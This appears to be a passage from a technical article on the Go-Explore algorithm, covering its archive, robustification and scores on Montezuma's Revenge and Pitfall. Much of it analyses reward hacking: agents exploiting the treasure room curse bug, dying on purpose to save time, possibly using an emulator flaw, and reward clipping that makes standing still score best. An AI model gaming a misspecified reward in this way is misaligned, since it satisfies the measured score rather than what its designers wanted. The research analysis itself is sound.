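Here $n$ is the number of cells that the settings produce from the sample, $T$ is the target number, and $H$ measures how evenly the frames are spread over the cells, on a scale from 0 to 1. Settings that hit the target and spread the frames perfectly evenly have $O = 1$. Settings that produce four times the target number of cells have a denominator of 2, so $O$ is at most 0.5.

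When Go-Explore uses domain knowledge, a cell is defined by the level, the room, Joe's position on a coarse grid, and the keys he holds, identified by the rooms they came from. Short handwritten programs extract this information from the screen. The network that finally plays the game takes only the pixels as input.

The fifth step replaces a cell's stored route if the new route has a higher score, or the same score and fewer actions. Go-Explore does not splice the better route into the routes of cells further along, because two states in one cell can differ slightly, and actions that worked from the old state might fail from the new one.

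This rule explains why the description of a cell should include keys. Suppose Joe has a key and stands beside a door he does not need to open. Opening it raises his score but uses up the key. If cells ignored keys, the higher score would overwrite the entry in which he still had the key, and the archive would lose the state needed to finish the level. Including keys in the description keeps both entries. The difference may not show in the small grey images, because the display of Joe's keys takes up little of the screen.

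Go-Explore compares the scores of action sequences only when they reach the same cell. A sequence that loses points on the way to a cell stays in the archive until Go-Explore finds a better one to that cell, so a deceptive reward like the one in version B of the corridor does not stop the search. But the rule also keeps the highest-scoring sequence when the points come from unintended behavior. In most of the 2019 runs that finished the first level without domain knowledge, that sequence exploited a bug in the treasure room.

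### Twenty correct choices in a row

A small example shows how much the archive saves. An agent has to choose between left and right 20 times, and only one sequence is correct. Any mistake sends it back to the start, and it gets a reward only at the end. If it chooses at random, it succeeds on average once in $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ attempts.

With an archive, the agent can keep one cell for each number of correct choices so far. On each try, it restores a cell and makes one choice. If it always explores from the newest cell, half its tries succeed, so the whole sequence of 20 choices takes 40 tries on average.

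If the agent selects cells uniformly, it wastes more and more tries on old cells as the archive grows. With $k$ cells in the archive, it selects the newest one time in $k$ and then chooses correctly half the time, so the next step forward takes $2k$ tries on average. The expected total is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{20} 2k = 20 \times 21 = 420.$$

An attempt without the archive can include several choices, so counting choices is fairer than counting attempts. Random play needs 2,097,150 choices on average, compared with 420 when selecting cells uniformly and 40 when always selecting the newest cell. If the agent had to replay the stored choices each time instead of restoring the state, uniform selection would need 3,080. Most of the reduction therefore comes from remembering the route and repeating it without errors. Restoring the state reduces the number of choices by a further factor of about seven.

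The example assumes that each correct choice leads to a new cell. If all 20 positions looked alike and shared a cell, the archive would not help.

### The debt to MAP-Elites

Go-Explore's archive comes from MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm designed to find many different good solutions at once. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) introduced the algorithm, and Clune later worked on Go-Explore. The user chooses a measure of performance, such as a robot's speed, and some features in which solutions can vary, such as the robot's height and weight. The algorithm divides the possible combinations of height and weight into cells and keeps the fastest known robot in each. It repeatedly picks a stored robot at random, makes a changed copy, and tests the copy. It stores the copy if the cell for its height and weight is empty or holds a slower robot.

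Like MAP-Elites, Go-Explore divides its archive into cells, keeps the best entry in each, and uses nearly the same rule for replacing it. The main difference is that MAP-Elites produces new solutions by changing a complete one and running it again from the beginning, while Go-Explore leaves the stored route unchanged and continues from its end.

Suppose MAP-Elites has stored a list of 20 two-way choices, of which only the last is wrong. Changing one choice at random fixes the last one 1 time in 20 and otherwise breaks a correct one. Go-Explore restores the state after the 19 correct choices and gets the last one right half the time. This advantage grows with the length of the sequence. But extending a stored solution only makes sense when the solution unfolds over time. MAP-Elites can also handle problems such as designing a robot's body, where there is no halfway point to continue from.

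The archives also serve different purposes. Mouret and Clune wanted the whole map because it shows how performance varies with the chosen features. On Atari, Go-Explore uses only the best sequence from each run's archive once the run ends.

Ecoffet and colleagues trace the idea of recording known states and exploring beyond them back at least to E³, an algorithm by Kearns and Singh. E³ was not practical for problems with as many possible states as a video screen, but Go-Explore could use the idea on Atari because it grouped states into cells.

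### From a memorised sequence to a policy

The exploration phase produces a list of joystick actions that works only if the game responds exactly as it did before. If one action comes late, the character may jump too late to clear a skull, and the rest of the list is useless. Robustification trains a neural network to match the list's performance despite random disturbances to the game. It uses the backward algorithm, which Salimans and Chen (2018) developed in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* to learn from a human player.

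The backward algorithm starts training near the end of the demonstration. It moves the starting point back whenever at least 20% of attempts score as much as the demonstration did from there, so the agent has only a short new stretch to learn at each stage. To learn how to get the first key, for example, the agent starts right in front of the key and needs only a single jump. It then starts halfway up the ladder that leads to the key, then in front of the rolling skull, then on the rope, and finally at the beginning of the game.

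Salimans and Chen tested the algorithm on a toy problem much like the twenty choices, in which one action leads forward along a cliff and the other leads over the edge. An agent without a demonstration needs on the order of $2^N$ steps to get its first reward on a cliff with $N$ positions. An agent with a demonstration learns the last choice first and works backwards, taking on the order of $N$ steps for each position, or $N^2$ in total. For 20 positions, that is roughly 400 steps instead of a million. OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma’s Revenge from a single demonstration* (2018), an earlier announcement of the work, described the growth as linear, which is true of the number of stages but not the number of steps.

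For Montezuma's Revenge, the researchers recorded a demonstration that scored 71,500 points, using a tool that let them rewind the game and correct mistakes. The trained agent scored 74,500. It collected more diamonds than the demonstrators had, and it used a key that reappears after a while, a feature the researchers had not known about. The agent could improve on the demonstration because it was trained to score points and was free to depart from what the demonstrators did.

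But with sticky actions, the agent's average score fell to 10,000. Training had taken two weeks on 128 GPUs, and the researchers could not measure how consistent the method was because repeating the training would have taken too much computation. They mentioned in their announcement that some runs failed altogether.

Go-Explore generates its own demonstrations. In 2019, Ecoffet and colleagues added sticky actions and a random delay of up to 30 actions at the start of the game during robustification. When they trained on a single demonstration that finished the first level, only 40% of attempts succeeded. They therefore gave each network ten demonstrations from different runs and picked one at random for each training episode. All five networks trained this way succeeded.

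Robustification also removes the side effects of seeking novelty. Agents trained with a novelty bonus often jump for no reason or wander into dead ends. In this version of Go-Explore, novelty affects only where the search goes, and the final network trains on the game's own rewards. Discounting makes earlier rewards worth more, so the network tends to drop detours the search took. However, because the game score is the network's only objective, any fault in the score also affects the policy.

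### The scores

The table gives the main results on Montezuma's Revenge. The 2021 figures come from the preprint of *First return, then explore*. All five results are averages from final tests with sticky actions.

| Version | Cells | Exploration | Networks in robustification | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 11 × 8 images | 100 runs of 1.2 billion frames | 5 | 43,763 |
| 2019 | domain knowledge | 50 runs of 600 million frames | 5 | 666,474 |
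| 2021 | images of adjustable size | 50 runs of 2 billion frames | 5 | 43,791 |
| 2021 | domain knowledge | 100 runs of 1 billion frames | 10 | 1,731,645 |
| 2021, learned return | domain knowledge | 12 billion frames | none | 97,728 |

In the 2019 experiment without domain knowledge, 57 of the 100 exploration runs finished the first level, and one of these also finished the second. Ecoffet and colleagues took the best sequence from each of the 57 runs, excluding any that used the treasure room bug, and divided 50 of them among the five networks. The networks finished the first level in 99.8% of tests. They averaged 43,763 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 36,718 to 50,196, the lower end of which is slightly above the human expert's 34,900.

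Domain knowledge made the search much faster. All 50 runs finished the first level, after 58 million frames on average, compared with 640 million for the successful runs without domain knowledge. They finished the third level after 173 million. Later levels are nearly identical to the third, so the researchers ended the demonstrations there. The networks still finished 49.7 levels on average, with a mean score of 666,474.

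Many of these games ended only because they reached the standard time limit of 400,000 frames. Without the limit, the best run finished 1,441 levels in 28.7 hours of play and scored 18,003,200, compared with a human record of 1,219,200. The run averaged about 12,500 points per level, and almost all of its points came from repeats of the third level. Beyond that level, the score mostly measures how long the agent survives rather than how well it explores.

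A demonstration's score can be a misleading measure of its value for training. Go-Explore's demonstrations scored between 35,200 and 51,900, well below the 71,500 of the human demonstration that Salimans and Chen had used. But all of Go-Explore's demonstrations finished the third level, which the human one did not, and the networks trained on them scored about nine times as much as Salimans and Chen's agent. Ecoffet and colleagues attribute the gap to the quality of the demonstrations, although the two experiments also differed in other ways, including the number of demonstrations. Their explanation is plausible because an agent that has learned to finish the third level can repeat it.

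Go-Explore used domain knowledge to select cells as well as to define them. In 2019 each cell started with a weight of 1. It gained 10 if the archive had no entry for the same spot with more keys, 0.3 for each missing neighbour to the left or right, and 0.1 for each missing neighbour above or below. Go-Explore then divided the total by 10 for every level that the cell lay behind the furthest one reached. The search therefore strongly favoured states with many keys on the latest level, although the game gives no points for saving keys. The researchers had built part of their own idea of progress into the search without changing the reward. *TopoExplore* (2026), which proposes a search signal based on topology, still uses these weights unchanged in both its own method and its Go-Explore baseline, so that the two run under the same settings.

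In 2021, Ecoffet and colleagues tested Go-Explore without domain knowledge on 11 difficult Atari games. On Montezuma's Revenge the networks averaged 43,791, only 28 points more than in 2019. The closeness of the match must be partly luck, because the earlier confidence interval was wide, but it suggests that little was lost by replacing hand-tuned cells with automatically adjusted ones. The networks also did much better than the exploration phase, whose runs averaged 24,758. Ecoffet and colleagues explain that robustification is better at fine improvements to the score, and that each network could follow the best of its ten demonstrations.

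The domain-knowledge score rose from 666,474 to 1,731,645, but the cause is hard to identify because several parts of the method had changed. The time limit was now the main constraint. Without it, one agent often passed 40 million points, after the equivalent of about 58 hours of play.

Each network without domain knowledge in 2021 needed 30 billion frames of training, counting the ten exploration runs behind it, or about 15 times as many as the main RND experiments. But more training alone does not seem to close the gap with Go-Explore. Agent57, an agent with novelty bonuses from about the same time, trained for 100 billion frames and scored 9,352 in an easier test without sticky actions. Go-Explore's large lead on Montezuma's Revenge does not extend to every hard game, since Agent57 did better on four of the 11.

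### Returning by a learned policy

The last row of the table is for policy-based Go-Explore, which never restores a saved state. Instead, a neural network learns to return to any cell in the archive. The network trains with sticky actions from the start, so it needs no separate robustification.

The network receives the current screen and a goal cell. Such networks do badly when the goal is far away, so the algorithm gives the agent the cells of the stored route as goals, one at a time. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each cell it reaches on the way and 3 for the last one, in addition to the game's own rewards, which are limited to between −2 and 2. Reaching any of the nine cells after the current goal also counts, and the agent then continues from there, so it does not have to follow the route exactly.

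Like a novelty bonus, the reward for following a route is added to the game's objective, but it does not fade with repeated visits, so the agent can keep returning to old frontiers. To limit derailment, the algorithm makes the agent's actions more random only when the agent takes longer to reach the next cell than the stored route did.

Once the agent arrives, it is equally likely to explore by taking random actions, as before, or by having the network head for further cells, including neighbouring ones not yet in the archive. At first the two methods found new cells equally fast, but by the end of training the network had found more than four times as many as the random actions. Random actions have to get past every new skull by luck, whereas a network that has learned to jump over one skull can use the skill again.

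The average of 97,728 is nearly three times the human expert's score, so Go-Explore can beat human players without restoring saved states. The version that restores them, also with domain knowledge, scored about eighteen times as much, at 1,731,645. That ratio probably overstates the difference in exploration, since most of the larger score comes from repeating the third level. Exploring without saved states does take longer, though, because the agent has to play its way back to a cell before every round of exploration. Another team independently developed a similar method, called DTSIL. After 3.2 billion frames, policy-based Go-Explore led DTSIL by roughly 18,000 points, even though DTSIL was tested without sticky actions. Go-Explore's score was still rising when training stopped at 12 billion frames.

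## Faults in Montezuma's Revenge that high-scoring agents exploited

Each level of Montezuma's Revenge ends in a treasure room full of gems. The player's character, Joe, should have a few seconds to grab as many as he can before he falls through the floor into the next level, according to AtariProtos, a site about Atari cartridges.

A bug known as the treasure room curse lets a player stop the fall by continuing to push against the right side of the room, where Joe came in, until the music stops. Joe can then collect as many treasures as he likes, but he can never leave. Atari Compendium's *Montezuma's Revenge*, a page of players' discoveries, describes the bug and credits Enrique Rodriguez with finding it.

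### How Go-Explore found the curse

Go-Explore found the same trick in 2019. New gems worth 1,000 points each keep appearing in the room, so a route that triggers the curse can earn points indefinitely. Of the 100 exploration runs without domain knowledge, 57 finished the first level. Ecoffet and colleagues found that in 51 of those, the highest-scoring route used the curse.

Go-Explore is well suited to setting off this trigger because it repeats its previous action with 95% probability. If Joe has to push right for three seconds, or 45 actions, then once he starts, he keeps going long enough at least $0.95^{45}$, or about 10%, of the time. This would almost never happen if the agent picked each action independently. Go-Explore can also restore a saved state in the treasure room and try again.

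The archive then kept each gem as progress, because a route with one more gem has a higher score and replaces the stored one. Later rounds start from there. In the 2019 version, each replacement also reset the cell's selection count to zero. Under the settings for these runs, the reset raised the weight of a much-visited cell from about 1 to about 4. This made Go-Explore about four times as likely to select it as another much-visited cell, almost as if it were newly discovered.

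The curse is much like version C of the corridor, in which a coin gives a reward at every step and locks the door. But it makes the score misspecified only if staying in the room earns more than any other way of playing. The best networks with domain knowledge averaged 1,731,645 points within the limit of 400,000 frames, or 1,000 points every 3.9 seconds. To beat them, Joe would have to collect gems faster than that. This seems possible, since he can collect several in a few seconds on a normal visit, but Ecoffet and his co-authors do not report how fast new gems appear. If they appear more slowly, the curse is a deceptive reward, and a good enough player earns more by leaving. The runs without domain knowledge were far from that good, and only one of them finished the second level.

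### Filtering the demonstrations

To keep the bug from inflating their scores, Ecoffet and colleagues removed it from the demonstrations used to train the final networks. For each run, they found the highest level that any route in the archive had reached, dropped every route that ended on a lower level, and took the highest-scoring route left. For example, if an archive held a 90,000-point route ending in the treasure room of level 1 and a 25,000-point route ending on level 2, they would keep the second. This works because the bug traps Joe in the treasure room, so a route that reached level 2 cannot have used it on level 1.

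The filter would miss a route that used the curse on the furthest level reached. That would require a run to reach the treasure room of level 2 without getting to level 3. This was probably rare, because only one run finished level 2.

The filter also relied on information that was not available to the search. The cells in these runs were small grey images with no level number, and Ecoffet and his co-authors class the level number as domain knowledge. In their other runs, they tracked it with a program that added one whenever Joe left the treasure room, which requires knowing the map. Yet in their abstract, they describe the score of over 43,000 as achieved "without being provided any domain knowledge". That is true of the search and of the final network, which takes only pixels as input, but not of the filter, which determined what the network would learn from.

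Without this step, most of the demonstrations would have used the curse, and robustification would probably not have removed it. Sticky actions ruin precisely timed jumps but make little difference to a player holding the joystick in one direction.

The filter changed the demonstrations but not the reward. The networks still trained on the game score, so any network that discovered the curse on its own would have gained by using it. The published average for the exploration phase seems to include the cursed routes, because the researchers describe filtering only when choosing demonstrations. That average was 57,439 points over all 100 runs, including the 43 that never finished the first level. It is higher than both the human expert's 34,900 and the trained networks' 43,763.

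### Why runs with domain knowledge used the bug less

In the runs with domain knowledge, none of the highest-scoring routes used the curse, so Ecoffet and colleagues did not need the filter. They attribute this to how these runs selected cells, which favoured the furthest level reached. The selection weight of the treasure room on level 1 fell to a tenth once a route reached level 2, and to a thousandth once a route reached level 4. The search therefore spent little time collecting gems in old treasure rooms. It finished 9.1 levels on average, and its best routes averaged 148,220 points. A cursed route on the first level would have needed more than 100 gems to match that score.

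It probably also helped that these runs were set to give no weight to how often Go-Explore had visited or selected a cell, so picking up another gem did not make a cell more likely to be selected again.

The preference for later levels gave the search a measure of progress besides the score, and it happened to favour leaving the treasure room. Both sets of runs had the same scoring and the same bug.

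### The scoring rule of 2021

In 2021, Ecoffet and colleagues began counting only end-of-episode scores in the exploration phase, and took demonstrations only from routes that had reached the end of an episode. They introduced the rule for games like Skiing, where rewards can be negative and a high score partway through may be followed by unavoidable losses. It could also have affected the curse, because if Joe is stuck in the treasure room, his score counts only once he has lost all his lives or the episode has reached 400,000 frames.

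If nothing in the room can kill the player's character, a cursed route has to last the full 100,000 actions, which takes at least 1,000 rounds of exploration joined end to end. With one gem per round, such a route would score a million points and raise the average of the 50 runs by 20,000. The actual average was 24,758, so at most one run could have included such a route. The average was also less than half the 2019 average, although the new runs were longer. Both figures fit the idea that cursed routes mostly stopped counting.

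The evidence is indirect, however. The researchers had also changed the cells and how Go-Explore selected them, which could have lowered the average too. They note that in games without negative rewards, the best score at the end of an episode is usually equal or close to the best in the whole archive. If that was true of Montezuma's Revenge, the rule cannot have excluded many high-scoring cursed routes. The 2021 preprint does not mention the curse or a filter against it. The new rule probably made the curse less useful as a side effect, but no experiment isolated the size of this effect.

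### A score that starts again from zero

According to Atari Compendium, a player who uses the curse can collect enough treasure to make the score roll over at one million. Ecoffet and colleagues ran into the same limit in 2021, when their networks could pass a million points.

The Arcade Learning Environment calculates the reward from the change in score, so the rollover produces a large negative reward. If the score is 999,900 and Joe picks up a gem worth 1,000 points, the counter rolls over to 900 and the agent receives a reward of −999,000 instead of 1,000. An agent trained on this reward would have reason to stop just short of a million. The fault also limits the total reward an agent can get from the curse, because each rollover cancels the reward from the gems collected before it.

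Ecoffet and his co-authors patched the software and could then show that their networks could beat the human record of 1,219,200. They wrote that no previous work had come close to a score that would trigger the fault in this game. That claim must exclude their own 2019 run, which scored 18,003,200 points and so passed the million mark 18 times.

The same fault may have affected their results on other games. In eight of them, including Frostbite, Road Runner and Video Pinball, the best scores from the exploration phase averaged between 996,000 and 999,999. The researchers do not explain this, but five separate runs of a game are unlikely to average so close to a million unless something stopped them there. If the emulator subtracted a million points each time the counter rolled over, the best route in the archive would be one that ended just before a rollover. The size of the counter, rather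 than the ability of the search, would then have limited these scores.

### Giving up lives

Ecoffet and colleagues reported a second emulator fault in 2021, which stops an agent on its last life from advancing to the next level in the Arcade Learning Environment's version of Montezuma's Revenge, although a player of the original game can. Agents trained with policy-based Go-Explore, which learns to travel back to cells instead of restoring saved states, often reached the treasure room on their last life and got stuck.

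The agents ran out of lives because they had learned to die on purpose. When Joe dies, he reappears at the point where he entered the room. Dying does not reduce the score, so the agents used it to get past hazards or to return to the entrance more quickly.

Two features of the method would have encouraged the agent to lose lives to save time. Cells do not record how many lives Joe has left, so if two routes reach a cell with the same score, the archive keeps the shorter one even if it loses a life. Discounting also favors faster routes. With this agent's discount factor of 0.99, reaching a reward 50 actions sooner makes it worth 1.65 times as much. Rewards 500 actions away keep less than 1% of their value, so losing a life that Joe might need by then hardly matters.

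In 2019, Ecoffet and colleagues called losing a life in Montezuma's Revenge "a strict waste of time" because it returns the agent to a place it has already seen. They ended every episode at the first death, which made it easier to track which room the agent was in. Their search therefore could not have found any benefit to losing a life.

Human players use the tactic too. Lobsterzelda's *Submission #6398* describes a run, made with software tools that allow very precise play, that finishes all three levels in just over three minutes. Joe dies deliberately at five points because that is the fastest way out of the room. The goal was speed, not points, so the tactic does not depend on a flaw in the scoring.

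To avoid the last-life bug, Ecoffet and his co-authors ended the episodes of policy-based Go-Explore at the first death. They say this doesn't simplify the game. If anything, it makes the game harder, because a single mistake ends the episode, while the networks from robustification could play on until they had lost all their lives. The change also made it useless to sacrifice a life, though the reward stayed the same.

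### The key that reappeared

The agent that Salimans and Chen trained from one human demonstration used a key that reappears after a while. In their December 2018 paper, they call this "a feature of the game that was unknown to us".

The notes published with OpenAI's *atari-reset* code give another explanation, that the agent made the key reappear by exploiting "a flaw in the emulator". A copy of the code has the full sentence, which places the event at 4:25 in the video. The paper gives the same time, so both accounts are about the same key.

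The agent exploited a bug if the key comes back only in the emulator, but used a rule unknown to the researchers if it also comes back in the original game. Neither account mentions a test on an original cartridge. The paper is probably the later account, because the code accompanied a blog post from July 2018, but Salimans and Chen do not say why the explanation changed. The key may not have affected the score much, since the agent beat the demonstration by only 3,000 points and they attribute that lead to extra diamonds.

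### Bugs in the game, bugs in the emulator and legal tactics

| Finding | Origin | Effect on the agent | Researchers' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure room curse | bug in the original game | unlimited gems, but no way out | dropped cursed routes from the demonstrations |
| Score rollover | limit of the game's counter, misread by the emulator software | false loss of a million points | patched the software |
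| No new level on the last life | bug in the emulator software | stuck in the treasure room | ended episodes at the first death |
| Sacrificed lives | no bug | faster progress | none aimed at the tactic itself |
| Reappearing key | game feature or emulator bug | an extra key | none |

Of the confirmed bugs, only the curse helped agents score. The rollover and the last-life bug held them back, which gave the researchers a reason to look for a cause. A bug that raises the score is harder to notice because the results look better.

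### Did the search expose a wrong objective?

There is a good case that Go-Explore revealed how much the curse matters to a learning agent. Players had already recorded the curse, but their record did not show this. Go-Explore preferred the curse in 51 of 57 runs. Earlier agents that learned without human demonstrations rarely finished the first level. Agents trained from demonstrations scored far more, but the best of them, trained by Salimans and Chen, largely followed the route it had been shown. The score could seem a sound objective because few agents had found their own way to the place where it went wrong.

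But the search produced only a list of actions with a high score. Calling the result a fault required some idea of what Joe was supposed to do. In Parker Brothers' manual, *Montezuma's Revenge* (1984), the object of the game is to reach the treasure and escape with the loot. The documentation for Gymnasium, a software library that researchers use to run the game, describes the goal similarly on its *MontezumaRevenge* page. A player trapped by the curse has the treasure and cannot escape, but the reward does not depend on escaping.

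Researchers had different views of the goal. When Salimans and Chen announced their agent, they described the game score as "what we care about". By that standard, a route that collects gems forever is an excellent result, and the 2019 filter threw away the best demonstrations. Ecoffet and colleagues evidently wanted something else from a solution, even though they reported their results as scores. They treated the curse as an amusing bug rather than a problem with using the score as the objective, and suggested that companies could use such searches to find bugs before releasing a product.

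Someone who did not already know about the curse could still have spotted it. An evolutionary algorithm found a scoring bug in another Atari game, Q*bert, that its researchers had not known about. In Montezuma's Revenge, comparing each run's highest-scoring route with the route that reached the furthest level would have been enough. The two routes differed in 51 of the 57 runs, and anyone who looked into the difference would have found Joe standing in the treasure room. This comparison requires no knowledge of the bug, but a person has to choose a second measure of progress, in this case the level reached.

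The sacrificed lives would not have shown up in the level number, because an agent that dies to save time can also finish levels sooner. Whether this is a fault depends on what people want from the agent. It is good play for a speedrunner, but someone who wanted Joe to survive would have to include his lives in the reward.

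## Pitfall and its misleading penalties

Activision published Pitfall for the Atari 2600 in 1982. The player guides an explorer, Pitfall Harry, through 255 jungle rooms that form a loop. The game's manual, *Pitfall! Instructions* (1982), lists 32 treasures, eight each of money bags worth 2,000 points, silver bars worth 3,000, gold bars worth 4,000 and diamond rings worth 5,000. There is about one treasure for every eight rooms.

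Harry loses 100 points when he falls down a hole. He also loses points when he trips on a log, and he loses more the longer he touches it. Scorpions, fires, snakes, crocodiles, swamps, quicksand and tar pits don't reduce the score, but each kills Harry, who has three lives. The game ends after 20 minutes or when he loses his last life.

A player who visited every room on the surface would have 4.7 seconds for each. The game also has tunnels, where one screen covers the same distance as three rooms above. David Crane, the game's designer, warns in the manual that nobody can collect all the treasures in time without using some of them.

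### The highest possible score

The treasures add up to $8 \times (2{,}000 + 3{,}000 + 4{,}000 + 5{,}000) = 112{,}000$ points. In 2019, Ecoffet and colleagues gave this as the maximum score, but in the same paper they listed a human record of 114,000.

According to the manual, the player starts Pitfall with 2,000 points, so a perfect game ends with 114,000 on the screen. An agent's reward counts only changes in score, so the agent can earn at most 112,000. An agent that does nothing has a recorded score of 0, although the screen shows 2,000.

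The same difference may affect other comparisons with people. Ecoffet et al. list 6,464 points for an average human and 47,821 for an expert. If researchers read those scores off the screen, each includes 2,000 points that agents do not get.

### Why agents stood still

Before Go-Explore, no agent had averaged more than zero on Pitfall unless it learned from human demonstrations or was tested on a deterministic version of the game. DQN averaged −286 points. Later agents mostly came closer to zero. Rainbow scored 0, Ape-X −1 and RND −3, while two other agents with novelty bonuses scored −186 and −259. According to Ecoffet and his co-authors, training usually produces an agent that stands still or moves back and forth near the start.

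An untrained agent moves at random, so it trips on logs and falls down holes long before it reaches a treasure. As in version B of the corridor, all its early experience favours standing still.

Pitfall's penalties are deceptive, but the reward itself is sound. The game's manual gives the highest possible total, 112,000 points, whereas nobody knows that figure for most hard-exploration games. Earning it requires collecting every treasure without falling down a hole or tripping on a log. The Farama Foundation, which maintains the Gymnasium library, likewise describes the reward as points gained for treasure and lost through misfortunes.

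The reward omits one goal in the manual, which is to collect the treasures "in the shortest possible time". Speed affects the score only because of the 20-minute limit. But this omission cannot explain why agents stood still, since an agent that does nothing earns 0 of a possible 112,000 points. A better explorer would start moving once it had found a treasure and learned how to reach it again.

### What clipping does to a treasure

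Reward clipping, a common training convention, made the deception worse. A typical reward is about 1 point in some Atari games and more than 1,000 in others, which makes it hard to train agents for all of them with the same settings, so researchers often clip every reward to between −1 and +1. In Pitfall, clipping gives the loss of a single point as much weight as the gain from a diamond ring. It also makes falling down a hole, which loses the player 100 points, no worse than briefly touching a log.

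Suppose a route has 50 one-point penalties and ends at a diamond ring. The table compares the route with standing still, without discounting.

| Reward used in training | 50 penalties | Diamond ring | Total for the route | Standing still |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True score | −50 | 5,000 | 4,950 | 0 |
| Clipped to between −1 and +1 | −50 | 1 | −49 | 0 |
| Multiplied by 0.001 | −0.05 | 5 | 4.95 | 0 |

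The route to the ring would still be worth taking under the true score if it incurred 4,999 one-point penalties, but clipping reduces the ring's reward to 1, so a single penalty cancels it. An agent that collected all 32 treasures but took 50 one-point penalties would have a clipped return of −18, even though its game score would be 111,950, close to perfect.

By clipping the reward, researchers in practice added a misspecification to a game whose own reward was sound. The highest clipped total, 32, requires the same flawless game as the highest true score, so the objective is still right for a perfect player. But an agent that is still learning cannot play flawlessly, and sticky actions make flawless play hard even for a good agent. If every route to a treasure incurs at least two penalties, the best policy under clipping is to stay put. Standing still and the route in the table also meet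 Skalse and colleagues' definition of a hackable pair, because clipping reverses which one scores higher.

Clipping also gives every treasure the same reward. If an agent has time to collect either one diamond ring or two money bags, the ring earns more points in the game (5,000 versus 4,000), but the bags earn twice the clipped reward.

Discounting can have a similar effect without any clipping. Suppose the ring is 1,000 actions away, or just over a minute of play, and the 50 penalties come at regular intervals on the way. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the ring is worth 0.2 points at the start and the penalties subtract 4.5, so the agent should stay where it is. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the ring is worth about 1,840 points and the penalties subtract 31.

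It is unclear how much clipping contributed to the early scores. Pop-Art, which rescales rewards automatically instead of clipping them, still averaged −3 on Pitfall. Rescaling rewards does not help an agent that has never found a treasure. Clipping matters more once the agent has treasures to learn from, as in robustification.

### Scaling instead of clipping

For robustification in 2019, Ecoffet and colleagues multiplied Pitfall's rewards by 0.001 instead of clipping them. They say that clipping makes learning "nearly impossible" in this game, although they give no scores for a network trained with clipping. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change how policies rank, so it cannot distort the objective. After scaling, each treasure was worth between 2 and 5, close enough to the usual clipped rewards that the researchers could keep most of their settings from Montezuma's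 Revenge.

In 2021, Ecoffet and colleagues replaced this hand-picked number with a formula for all games:

$$m = \frac{10}{\mu}.$$

Here $m$ is the number that multiplies every reward, and $\mu$ is the average absolute value of the discounted sum of future rewards, taken over all steps of the demonstrations. If $\mu$ is 5,000, then $m$ is 0.002, which makes a diamond ring worth 10 and a one-point penalty worth −0.002. The exploration phase doesn't need this scaling because it only checks which of two scores is higher.

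Penalties also interfered with a rule for saving time. The backward algorithm stopped any attempt whose score was lower than the demonstration's score 50 actions earlier. If a demonstration lost a point at action 20, an agent that copied it exactly would have a score of −1 at action 50. The algorithm would then stop the agent, because the demonstration's score at action 0 was 0. Ecoffet and his co-authors changed the rule in 2019 to allow a deficit of 250 points, enough for two falls down a hole.

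### Rooms that look alike

Go-Explore keeps new cells even if reaching them lost points, so the penalties should not have stopped it. But in 2019 it found only about 22 of the 255 rooms and no treasure when its cells were the same small grey images that had worked in Montezuma's Revenge. It discovered most of its cells in the first 500 million frames and very few after that.

This probably happened because many of Pitfall's rooms look alike. To fit the game into four kilobytes, Crane had the program generate each room from an eight-bit number, which sets the trees, the ground and the hazards. The same hazards therefore recur in different parts of the jungle. If the downscaled image of a new room matches a cell already in the archive, Go-Explore treats the room as already visited.

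Ecoffet and his co-authors tried finer images with 16 levels of grey instead of 8. These runs found up to 30 rooms and kept discovering new cells, but ran out of memory at 50 gigabytes before finding a treasure.

The underlying difficulty is partial observability, meaning the current screen does not show everything a player needs to choose the right action. In one of Go-Explore's routes, Harry passes through two rooms that each have a blue pool, a swinging vine, three rolling logs and a scorpion. He has to cross one from right to left and the other from left to right. The only reliable differences on the screen are the score and the clock, whose small white digits change constantly. A player can solve the problem by remembering which rooms came before.

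### Adding the room number

In the version with domain knowledge, each cell consisted of the room number and Harry's position on a coarse grid. The room number is not on the screen, so a program tracked it as Harry moved between rooms. The program had to account for tunnels, which skip three rooms at a time, and for the last room connecting to the first.

This was enough for the search to find all 255 rooms. The best routes averaged 70,264 points over 40 runs, or about 20 treasures of average value. Even the worst run found a route worth 47,534 points, close to the expert human's average.

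Go-Explore stopped finding new rooms and cells after about two billion frames. Scores rose for another billion, as it replaced routes to known cells with higher-scoring ones, and then stalled well below the maximum. The researchers call this a local optimum, meaning that no stored route led on to a better one. The 20-minute time limit may explain it. The archive keeps the highest-scoring route to each cell, even if that route has used up most of the time, and discards a lower-scoring one that would have left time for more treasure.

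Robustification on the full routes failed in all five attempts, each of which used a single demonstration covering the whole game. The network learning from the demonstration received only the screen, without the room number, so it faced the same look-alike rooms as the image-based search. It had some built-in memory, but the backward algorithm starts most episodes partway through the game, when that memory holds no earlier rooms.

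Ecoffet and his co-authors therefore shortened the demonstrations. They cut all routes at ten minutes, picked the highest-scoring one from each run and cut it again just after its last treasure. The resulting demonstrations lasted about nine minutes and averaged 35,824 points. Ten networks, each trained on four of these demonstrations, averaged 59,494 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 49,042 to 72,721. The highest score in a single game was 107,363.

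The networks' average was also well above the 45,643 points of the best demonstration. Avoiding a few more logs and holes could not account for that large a difference, so the networks must have collected treasures that their demonstrations did not include. They had time because the demonstrations ended about halfway through the game. It is unclear whether shorter demonstrations were necessary, since the researchers also increased the number of demonstrations per network from one to four and had no time to test several full-length demonstrations together.

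### The scores in 2021

The 2021 version used ten demonstrations per network, all running to the end of the game. With domain knowledge, the networks averaged 102,571 points, which is below the maximum by about the value of three average treasures. Long demonstrations were therefore not the whole problem in 2019, but the researchers had changed too many other things to show which change fixed it.

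Without domain knowledge, the networks averaged 6,954 points, or about two treasures. With automatically adjusted images, the search no longer failed completely, as it had in 2019. But the gap between the two versions was much wider than one might expect from the room number. Using domain knowledge to choose which cells to explore from had helped in Montezuma's Revenge but made little difference in Pitfall, so almost all the benefit came from the cells themselves, which kept similar rooms separate.

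The version that returns to cells with a learned policy also used domain knowledge and averaged 20,093 points after 10 billion frames. Its score was still rising when training stopped. It clipped game rewards to between −2 and +2, so the route with 50 penalties and a diamond ring would earn −48 in game reward. But following a stored route earned 1 per cell, and each room was nine cells wide, so crossing six rooms earned about 54, enough to outweigh the penalties.

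| Player | Score on Pitfall |
|---|---|
| DQN | −286 |
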